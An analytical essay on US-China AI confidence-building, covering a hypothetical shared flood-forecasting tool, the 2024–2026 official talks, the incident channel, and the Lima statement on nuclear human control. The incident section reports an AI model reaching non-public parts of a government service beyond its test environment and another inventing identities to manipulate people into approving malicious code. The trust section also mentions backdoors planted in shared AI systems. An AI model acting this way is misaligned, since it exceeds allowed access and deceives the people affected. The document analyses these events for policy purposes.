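# Confidence-building through low-stakes joint use of AI by the United States and China

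## Confidence-building and the idea of a shared AI tool

Confidence-building measures are steps that rival states take to reduce fear and misreading of each other without limiting either side's forces. Examples include a hotline between two capitals and a notice from one army to another before a large exercise. Scholars and officials now discuss such steps for artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China, which build the most advanced systems. In one version, the two governments would use the same AI system together on minor matters, and what they learned might give both a reason to rely on it for serious ones.

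Suppose that American and Chinese hydrologists give one AI system the same rainfall and river-gauge readings from the Mississippi and the Yangtze. Both teams record its forecasts before the water arrives and check them against the gauges afterwards. The system also translates technical documents between English and Chinese, and bilingual engineers on each side mark its mistakes. After two years of good results on both tasks, an official suggests using the system to search satellite images and inspectors' reports for signs that one side is breaking a missile treaty. Should these results count in favour of the proposal, and if so, how much?

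With a hundred gauges and one forecast a day for each, two years would yield 73,000 forecasts with known outcomes, though far fewer would be independent, since a single storm raises many gauges at once. They would form a large track record, meaning a record of a partner's or tool's successes and failures that people use to predict its later behavior. It is harder to say whether this would be a record of the right thing.

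### Confidence-building, arms control and verification

Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003) explain the reasoning behind confidence-building in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Preparations for defence often look just like preparations for attack, so a state may mistake its neighbour's exercise for the start of an invasion and strike first. More information makes that mistake less likely, so states set up hotlines, announce their manoeuvres and invite foreign observers. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and Western countries had to give notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, but they could still keep as many troops as they liked.

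Arms control usually means stricter measures that limit which weapons states may hold or what they may do with them. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of weapon. The two ideas overlap. Tulliu and Schmalberger count confidence-building as a branch of arms control that works on "perceptions rather than capabilities", and they include some limits on exercises and troop movements. The list in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures* even includes restrictions on the number of weapons in use. For AI, a narrower sense of confidence-building that excludes such limits is more useful, since a flood-forecasting project would not limit either side's forces. Such a project would still fit the UN list, which also includes cooperation on disaster prevention and hurricane tracking,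 though the hope that both sides would come to trust the tool itself is unusual.

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, points out that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on how well each state can tell whether the others comply. If both sides trusted a shared tool to check compliance, some treaties might become possible that are not possible now.

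Tulliu and Schmalberger divide verification into monitoring, analysis and determination, and they leave determination, the finding that someone has broken the rules, to states. An AI system could help with monitoring and analysis, but governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, according to an article in War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much of that uncertainty to accept. Better instruments would have reduced the uncertainty, but the two governments would still have had to make that judgement. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

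Ideas of this sort can be discussed in official or unofficial talks. In official talks, or Track I, representatives can make commitments on behalf of their governments. In unofficial dialogue, or Track II, scholars, former officials and company staff meet without that authority, so they are freer to try out proposals that their governments have not endorsed. Unofficial groups could run the flood trial themselves with an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it on their own computers. They would learn a good deal about the model but much less about how either government would behave with it.

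### Three things to trust

Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, observes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that discussions of AI governance often invoke trust in machines and trust in the people who design and deploy them. Between two states, it helps to separate those people into the other government and the company or laboratory that made the tool. As the flood case shows, trust in the tool, the other government or the developer can be misplaced even when trust in the other two is sound.

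A shared forecasting tool can fail because one government withholds data. For example, one side might operate a dam upstream and leave out its readings to avoid revealing how it manages the water. The forecasts for the towns below would then be wrong, even though the system would have done well with full data and neither it nor the company that built it was at fault.

Even if both governments share everything they promised and the forecasts are excellent, the company that hosts the system could secretly keep a copy of whatever the foreign hydrologists send. The maker would then have failed, and nothing in the forecasts would reveal it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, raise the worse possibility that someone could use a joint project to place a backdoor, a hidden means of access or control, in the infrastructure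 that both sides share. According to the online essay *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms-control talks. Each felt safe enough with its own chips but worried that the other's spies would tamper with a shared design.

The tool can also fail when both governments are honest and its maker has hidden nothing. For example, a typhoon could bring more rain than any storm in the system's training data, and the forecast could be two metres too low as a result.

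The 73,000 forecasts are therefore good evidence about the tool, at least for rivers and weather like those of the past two years. They are also some evidence about the other government, since its data either arrived on time or did not. They are almost no evidence about the maker, because anyone who planted a backdoor would want it to stay inactive until there was something valuable to gain by using it. The maker would probably also be an American or Chinese company, so suspicion of a government would extend to companies subject to its laws.

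### What counts as low stakes

A task counts as low-stakes here if its worst likely failure can be undone and does not affect either state's security. Translating a water pump manual easily meets both conditions, since an engineer who spots a wrong unit can correct it without further consequences.

Flood forecasting meets these conditions only if it is set up carefully. A missed flood can drown people, which is irreversible. The task is low-stakes only as long as the national weather and river services keep issuing their own warnings and the shared system runs beside them, so that no town decides whether to evacuate based on the shared system alone. River data can also be sensitive if they reveal how a large dam works.

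Joint testing of AI models is a harder case. Suppose both governments write a shared test of whether a model can help carry out cyberattacks. The testers can run it on an isolated computer and rerun it if it gives a wrong score, so it appears to satisfy the first condition. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that developers could use such a test to train models in the skill it measures. The project then affects security directly, and neither side can take back a test it has handed over. A shared test of translation accuracy would carry much less of that danger.

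### Who runs the system

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on aims but pursue them independently, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed shared intentions for AI. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model together. The kind of joint use needed in the flood case is a form of collaboration, because both sides apply the same AI system to a common task and can compare what it does. An American company and a Chinese ministry that run the same model for their own purposes are not engaged in joint use.

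There are at least three ways to set up the flood project, and they do not produce the same evidence.

- Each side runs its own copy of one model. The two teams confirm that their copies are identical, agree on the settings, feed in the same readings and compare the forecasts. Neither has to send its other work to a foreign server. The result is a record about a shared tool, and it stays one for as long as both keep the same version. Possession of the parameters does not rule out a fault that the maker planted in them, but it does let each side search for one.
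- Both sides query one hosted system. This is the simplest to start. The host, however, can see the questions, can replace the model overnight, and could in principle answer the two sides differently. The teams get a record about a shared tool only if the host freezes the version and lets both of them inspect the logs. Even then, part of what they are recording is the conduct of the host.
- Each side uses its own model and they compare results. Nobody has to trust a rival's maker, which is the attraction, and it resembles what the two nuclear powers did when each relied on its own chips. If two models built separately agree on the height of a flood, that is a reason to believe the forecast. But there is no shared tool here for the record to be about. What accumulates is evidence on two separate tools and on how candid the two governments are with each other.

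The first arrangement has another advantage for treaty work because each government could run its own copy on secret intelligence that it would never upload to the other's computers. The third arrangement may be much easier to agree on, but a government that chose it for that reason should not expect it to show later that a common checker is safe.

### The hopeful argument, link by link

The case for beginning with floods and translation is a chain of four claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

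1. Contact leads to small joint uses. The record of official and unofficial talks bears on this, and so do the judgements of experts and the public about particular projects. Goodwill may not be enough. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorise follow-through, the endorsement of leaders yields "a channel rather than a process".
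2. The joint uses leave a record. Earlier projects between rivals are relevant here, such as the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet teams worked on ways of verifying nuclear limits. So is the use that Americans and Chinese already make of each other's models.
3. The record justifies trust. Theories of cooperation, and laboratory experiments in which people begin with little at risk and raise the amount, bear mostly on trust in a partner. Whether a tool has earned trust depends on how it was scored, and on what.
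4. The trust carries over to graver tasks. For the tool, the evidence comes from tests of whether AI systems that do well on one kind of task do well on another. For governments, it comes from cases in which rivals moved, or failed to move, from small steps to large ones.

Published work on confidence-building supports the idea of starting small. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory, point out that such measures are often voluntary, are easy to modify or drop, and can grow into formal rules where trust is low. Tulliu and Schmalberger call it an established tenet that confidence-building can be a prologue to further arms control. They are more cautious about the common argument that rivals will accept such measures more readily than other kinds of arms control,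 which they think can be settled only in a particular context. Both works are about rules and agreements between states, and neither claims that a tool that works well on a minor task will work well on a major one.

The fourth link looks like the weakest because the features that make flood forecasting safe enough to share also limit what anyone can learn from sharing it. A government that has hidden missiles has much more to gain by lying about them than either government has by lying about rainfall. A state that is breaking a treaty will also try to fool any tool used to look for the evidence, a problem that doesn't arise in flood forecasting.

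According to Xiao, Western security practice tends to treat trust as something that rules and transparency build gradually, while Chinese practice more often treats it as a precondition of cooperation. If that is right, Beijing may want some trust before it agrees to the small joint uses that are supposed to create it. Xiao still favours limited cooperation on matters of low political sensitivity, such as exchanging information about AI failures and accidents, but the stated purpose is to make miscalculation less likely, and "strategic mutual trust" is not a realistic expectation for now.

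*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues for talks without relying on this chain. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, considers trust between the two powers unrealistic and unnecessary. Sheehan expects each country to make its own systems safer out of self-interest. Talks let each learn how well the other understands a danger, which is useful even if neither trusts the other's promises. This seems the stronger case for contact because it holds even if the third and fourth links fail. It offers no route to a treaty checker that both sides would accept, and Sheehan does not propose one.

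The talks so far have been exchanges of views. The two governments first met officially on AI in Geneva in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold a further dialogue, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com reproduced the American and Chinese texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both texts say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and both add a channel for AI incidents. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he reported an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according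 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these steps involves both governments applying one system to a common task, so none has started the kind of record that the flood case needs.

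## The official talks, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, they agreed that American and Chinese government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. The experts met once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and more than two years went by without a second round. In 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits. At the second, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel, a line on which either government could warn the other about an AI incident.

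After most of these meetings, each government published a readout, its own summary of what had happened. Readouts are much shorter than minutes, and governments write them with an audience in mind, so readers have to compare the two versions to learn what the two sides agreed.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House staff that advises the president on security, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. According to the American readout, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), the American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. It lists Chinese officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries,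 the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Yang Tao, director-general of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, according to a ministry readout translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

The table sets Watson's statement beside the official English version of the Chinese readout, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). "PRC" stands for the People's Republic of China.

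| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair, with people put first |
| World governance | Go on building a global consensus | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |
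| Next step | Keep lines of communication open while competing | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. The Chinese protest was mainly about export controls on the advanced chips that AI developers need. Watson does not explain what misuse the Americans had in mind, though Geopolitechs later guessed that it involved surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The official English translation of the Chinese protest says "restrictions and repression", while Geopolitechs translates the same words more mildly as "restrictions and pressure".

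### Why there was no joint statement

The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement and, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, no shared project or new rules. One possible reason is that the delegations were poorly matched. Yang's department manages relations with the United States, while other Chinese agencies usually handle technical negotiations on AI governance. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks as a way to stabilize the overall relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington sent people who worked on technology and security and wanted to discuss specific dangers.

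This is partly true, but it probably explains little. Officials from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator attended with Yang, so the relevant agencies were represented. Neither side was seeking a joint text. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes the participants as mid-level officials whose governments had set modest goals and expected no tangible outcome. The two sides would also have quarrelled over chips and disagreed about the role of the United Nations whoever led the delegations.

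Later events offer a rough test of whether better-matched teams help. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, without a second round of AI talks between such teams. In September 2026 officials responsible for trade led both teams, and within a week the two governments had published nearly identical sentences on AI. But by then both leaders wanted something to announce, and the negotiators had left chip controls out of the talks. The better match may have helped, but the 2024 statement suggests that the leaders' backing can produce an agreed statement without it.

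### Twenty-eight months without a second round

RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. Trump took office in January 2025, and his officials held their first round twenty months later. Geopolitechs describes Washington in this period as "relatively lukewarm" about an AI safety dialogue. The two governments were still negotiating about AI, but mostly about chips and access to computing power.

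This changed with Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Four days after it ended, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The White House had not yet formally announced one. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he confirmed that the two leaders had discussed them. He said it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but that he did want some. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, saying on CNBC that he expected the two countries to work out a protocol of good practice that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

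Specialists interpreted the summit differently. An analysis from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credits it with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views from a Stanford project, refers in its introduction to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. By July, when Reuters reported plans for the first official AI dialogue under Trump, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on China anyway (Asia Times, 2026).

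### The September texts

The first round under Trump took place in New York on 20 September 2026, as part of trade talks. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is about trade until its last sentence, which mentions that the teams also discussed AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the American account, in which Bessent proposed the alert system at this meeting, the two sides kept chip controls out of it, and Beijing had not yet answered.

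Xi's state visit to Washington followed later that week. On the Friday it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, still described the summit as having closed without a formal AI agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out shortly before midnight, and the Chinese text followed on Saturday. The passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reproduces, match in substance. They differ in three details:

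- The Americans wrote that the two countries "established" a dialogue. The Chinese wrote that the two sides had agreed on its establishment.
- The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese "in November 2026".
- In the American text the subject is "Super Intelligence (SI)", and the channel is for "SI incidents". In the Chinese text it is AI throughout.

The first two could be accidents of drafting. The third was deliberate on the American side at least, since Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and his administration prefers "super intelligence". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House announced Xi had agreed to the new term. The Chinese government did not use it, however, and the state news agency's report of the deal, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), uses "artificial intelligence". In November Bessent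 spoke in New York about the dialogue on "superintelligence", which Shi and Liu (2026) changed to "artificial intelligence" in their report for Xinhua, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*.

The difference between the two terms matters only if they cover different systems. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, and someone who read the American text that way would conclude that the channel was for only the most powerful systems. A Chinese official could then expect a warning about a fault in an ordinary chatbot that an American official saw no duty to send. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in November without defining it.

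The rest of the September outcome was also modest. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the outcome as an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders' personal dealings and more on regular contact between working officials. That matters for any joint project, because working officials would have to do tasks such as comparing test results.

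### Shenzhen, and the exchange promised for November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, The Straits Times reported. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

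Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm mood, with a brief hug and some hand-holding, but the arguments over AI chips and export controls continued. The two leaders also still disagreed about rules for AI. Trump said that rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted people to stay in charge of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, without any detail of what these would be.

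It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 17 November the governments had not yet announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a CNBC interview the day after the summit, Bessent presented the understanding on military decisions as a major achievement of the trip, but AsiaOne's account of the interview does not mention a dialogue session between officials. Perhaps the two governments counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. That would satisfy the wording of both September texts, which speak only of an "exchange", but it would barely fulfil the promise, since a short talk between presidents leaves little time to compare how each country tests its models. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

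### The incident channel

In mid-November, Bessent spoke of the channel as something the two countries were still setting up, so there was no record of its use to judge. EconoTimes pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff it, which incidents would call for an alert, or what the government that received one should do next.

The threshold for a warning would determine whether Washington should have told Beijing about two incidents from the summer of 2026. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

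Under a narrow threshold, limited to incidents that reach the other country's systems, the answer is no, judging by the published accounts. But with that threshold, the first alert may come after a model has broken into a Chinese network, when Chinese officials may suspect an attack and have little reason to believe an American message that it was an accident. A broad threshold would bring the warning earlier and give Chinese engineers time to prepare. But American officials would be reporting American companies' failures to a rival government, and the companies might respond by telling their own government less. The same problem would arise for Chinese companies. Negotiators could look for a threshold in between, such as an alert whenever a model acts outside its test environment on someone else's system, but each government would still need to learn of such events quickly from its own developers.

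### What the talks are for

The four main views on what official talks should aim for differ most in how much each government would have to rely on the other.

Sheehan's case for talks rests on each country's self-interest. It requires almost no reliance on the other side, because neither has to make promises that it could break. The September texts fit this argument well, since they commit the governments to exchange views and do not mention limits.

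Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, would go a little further. According to EconoTimes's summary, he thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that isn't sensitive, though distrust could hold up even these. Bessent suggested something similar when he spoke of comparing how the two countries test models before release. China's public summary did not list that topic, so it may have been only an American hope. There is more evidence that both governments want to keep AI out of the wrong hands. Bessent gave this as the purpose of the talks in May, and in September Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". In Geneva misuse had been an American complaint against China, but by 2026 both governments were describing it as a common danger, which is probably the clearest change in the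 record.

A technical exchange is also the aim closest to joint use. If two teams compare their testing methods, they could then run the same test on the same model and see whether their results match. A crisis line would lead less directly to joint use.

Others want the talks for that kind of crisis. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that EconoTimes cites, compares the need for them to the need for contact between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. LaRoche worries that the two countries share no criteria for when to notify each other of an incident and no understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, want Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before the first crisis. This seems right,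 because officials who have already met will find it easier to judge whether a message is sincere. But the receiver still has to believe the sender when the sender has most reason to lie, and earlier hotlines between the two countries have gone unanswered when they were needed.

The most ambitious aim is an agreed limit on how fast or how far companies develop AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2026 for stricter regulation of the most advanced systems, which he thought would need cooperation between the United States and China. He also insisted that China must not become the dominant AI power. Both governments at first rejected deliberate restrictions. Trump called the fears of catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media saw "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. The language had softened by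 the September summit, but Trump was still resisting new guardrails, and in Shenzhen he rejected global regulation. An agreed limit would also need a way to check compliance, and no public record shows that officials have begun to discuss one.

So far the two governments have agreed to the less demanding aims, an exchange of views and a line for alerts. It is reasonable to start with these, but the talks have not yet required either side to depend on the other for anything important.

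### Do the talks let Beijing stall?

One objection is that China gains from the talks even if the officials agree on nothing. If Geopolitechs is right that Beijing treats the dialogue as a way to support the wider relationship, each meeting gives China calmer relations. Chinese negotiators could then spend years exchanging views, occasionally objecting to chip controls, and putting off every practical step while Chinese companies catch up.

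This objection seems weak because the record of 2026 does not suggest that the United States was holding anything back to keep the talks going. American officials kept chip controls out of the September round, and the Commerce Department tightened them three days before Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that competition for the lead in AI had no bearing on the understanding about military decisions, and in the same interview called Chinese models "dangerous" and American leadership the best defence against them. Washington, like Beijing, was also slow to pursue talks. It showed little interest in a dialogue after January 2025, and Beijing made the first formal announcement in May 2026.

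The danger could grow if the talks became more useful. If a US administration delayed new chip controls, or a safety rule for its own companies, because it was waiting for a Chinese answer at the next round, Beijing would benefit from delaying. A simple precaution is to set dates for small practical steps, such as naming the people who will answer the incident channel, and to let other policy go ahead in the meantime. A government that missed a date would at least have to explain why.

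### What a readout can show about trust

A readout is fairly good evidence of who attended and of what the government issuing it wanted its own public to hear. When two governments separately publish the same commitment, as they did with the incident channel, their readouts are also good evidence that they made it, because either could easily have left it out or worded it differently. A claim that only one government makes deserves more caution. For example, the White House reported that Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not support that.

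Readouts reveal much less about whether either government believes the other. Both sides called the Geneva talks constructive but did not meet again for twenty-eight months, and governments use such words after good and bad meetings alike. A promise with a date is more useful because outsiders can check whether the two governments kept it, and the November exchange was the first such promise in this dialogue. The first real alert would be more useful still, especially if one government used the channel to admit an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies before the other found out. A government that only wanted to look cooperative would have little reason to do that.

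All of this bears on trust in the other government, and not on trust in an AI tool or its maker.

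## The leaders' statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden last met Xi as president in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never made such a statement before. The statement is a single sentence, and people have often taken it as a broader commitment than it is.

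### The wording in Washington and Beijing

The American readout follows the nuclear sentence with a broader one, in which the two leaders stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The first Chinese text, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024), lacks both this sentence and an American line about addressing the risks of AI systems and making them safer. It includes the nuclear sentence, but with "stressed" in place of the American "affirmed".

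About three and a half hours later the ministry posted a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which supplied the missing passages and changed the verb to "affirmed". The two governments' versions then matched almost word for word. The ministry's first text is mostly a list of lessons that Xi drew from four years of relations, with AI near the end, so its drafters may simply have shortened that part. Anyone who compared only the first two readouts would have wrongly concluded that Beijing had refused to endorse caution in military AI.

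The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI in either government's version, but the sentences around it do. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from China's state news agency Xinhua, makes the connection explicit with the phrase "human control, instead of AI". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered the nuclear sentence the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's. It linked the sentence to worries about Russian nuclear threats.

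### How it came about, and what Sullivan wanted from it

Little about the negotiation is public. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks of any kind. *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) is the White House transcript of a briefing in Lima by Biden's national security adviser. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently declined to join a declaration from Seoul, which the reporter summarised as ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied that only the Chinese could explain their decision. When pressed, he said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside a year earlier and now there was. Between Woodside and Lima, officials had met in Geneva, and American and Chinese experts had endorsed the principle of human control in unofficial talks,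 so the idea was at least familiar to both sides.

Sullivan did not think that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He saw a longer-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in these areas. The two countries had therefore started with a simple proposition, and he hoped that later officials would build on it in both AI safety and nuclear risk reduction. He described nuclear risk reduction as practices that help states avoid mistakes and miscalculation, much like confidence-building measures. But he predicted no further steps. When a reporter asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement, he said that the incoming administration had given no assurances about anything.

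### What the words cover

The word "maintain" implies that humans already control the decision, so the sentence requires no change from either government. Affirming a need is also weaker than promising to meet it. Sullivan told reporters that the readout would state the point as an agreement, but the nuclear sentence does not contain the word "agreement".

Neither text defines "human control." The term could describe a president questioning advisers for an hour, or an officer with thirty seconds to approve a recommendation on a screen. A government might even claim to keep human control if an official switched on a system that would launch weapons by itself under certain conditions, because a person had chosen those conditions.

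The statement's most important limit is that it covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. Before that decision, satellites and radars monitor for launches, analysts interpret the sensor data, and planners prepare options for a reply. Afterwards, communications systems carry the order to the crews. These tasks are all part of nuclear command and control, and the wording of the Lima sentence does not bar AI from any of them. Some later accounts wrongly describe the statement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, a mistake that headlines at the time may have encouraged. The headline of Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) is broader than the article's opening sentence, which is about decisions over use.

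Britain and France use broader language. Their stated policy is to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* quotes this policy next to the Lima sentence. "Informing" covers early warning and intelligence, and "executing" covers transmitting the order. This wording still allows AI at each stage, as long as people stay in control of the critical steps.

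### A human decision that rests on an AI warning

Suppose that a country uses an AI system to pick out missile launches in satellite images. The satellites record 1,000 ambiguous flashes a year, such as fires and sunlight on clouds. The system wrongly labels one in every 1,000 of them an attack, and it would recognise 99 out of 100 real attacks. If a real attack comes on average once in a hundred years, the country should expect one false alarm a year and 0.0099 true ones. When an alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is therefore

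0.0099 ÷ (0.0099 + 1) ≈ 1 per cent.

Suppose the president hears of an alarm and has ten minutes to respond. The briefing officer correctly says that the system is right about 99.9 per cent of flashes, and the president orders a counterstrike. The government has kept to the Lima sentence because a human made the decision, but the president acted on a warning that was about 99 per cent likely to be false.

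A second sensor would help a great deal. If a radar confirmed 99 in 100 real attacks but only one in 100 of the satellite system's false alarms, agreement between the two would raise the probability of a real attack to about 50 per cent. This holds only if the two systems err independently. If one AI model interprets both the satellite images and the radar returns, a single flaw could produce both alarms, and the president would hear of two confirmations when there was only one. Leaving the final decision to a human would not reveal the shared flaw.

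In its resolution, the General Assembly expressed concern about several parts of this problem, including misleading outputs, less time to respond, and automation bias, which usually means people's readiness to accept a machine's output.

This doesn't prove that states should keep AI out of early warning. If a better model cut false alarms to one every ten years, a single alarm would have a 9 per cent chance of being real instead of 1 per cent, and a government with such a model would have good reason to use it. The narrow wording of the Lima statement is easier to defend than it first appears, but it does not address the more likely route to a catastrophe.

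### Cost, visibility and what would have happened anyway

As a confidence-building measure, the statement required very little of the United States. The Biden administration had already adopted its own prohibition in a national security memo the month before, according to GZERO Media. China gave up slightly more. It has long resisted formal nuclear discussions with Washington on the ground that its arsenal is far smaller, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Agreeing to even a mild sentence makes that position a little harder to hold. A costly signal is an act that an untrustworthy government would find too burdensome to imitate, and the statement was at best a weak one, because neither side had to dismantle a system or cancel a programme.

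A breach would also be very hard to detect. Under the Helsinki Final Act, Western governments could look for large Soviet troop movements that Moscow had not announced. The software relevant to the leaders' statement would run inside a command post. An inspector who somehow got in would probably find an officer at a desk, no matter how much that officer actually decided. Without a definition of human control, the two governments could also disagree about whether the inspector had found a breach.

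Both governments would probably have acted the same way without the statement. Leaders already have strong reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in their own hands, because an automatic system might start a war they did not want. Sullivan's view that there was no imminent risk supports this. A rival learns almost nothing about a state's honesty from its promise to do something it would do anyway.

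The statement still had some value. Each side had some reason to feel reassured when the other agreed to it, since a refusal would have been alarming. Officials who later want to discuss warning systems can also start from a sentence that both presidents approved.

### Two declarations or a foundation

On one view, the Lima meeting produced two parallel declarations: each government described its own policy in its own document and accepted no duty that the other could later insist on. Sullivan called the outcome a foundation. If he was right, later governments should have built on it, and they have had several chances to do so.

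The first came at the United Nations on 1 December 2025, when the General Assembly passed a resolution that took note of the Lima sentence and quoted British and French policy. The Assembly urged other states to make declarations similar to the Lima sentence. It also went much further, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urging nuclear states to publish doctrines that put this into practice. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the two parties to the Lima statement, the United States voted against the resolution and China abstained. Russia, North Korea, Israel, Britain and France also voted against it, according to RSIS (2026).

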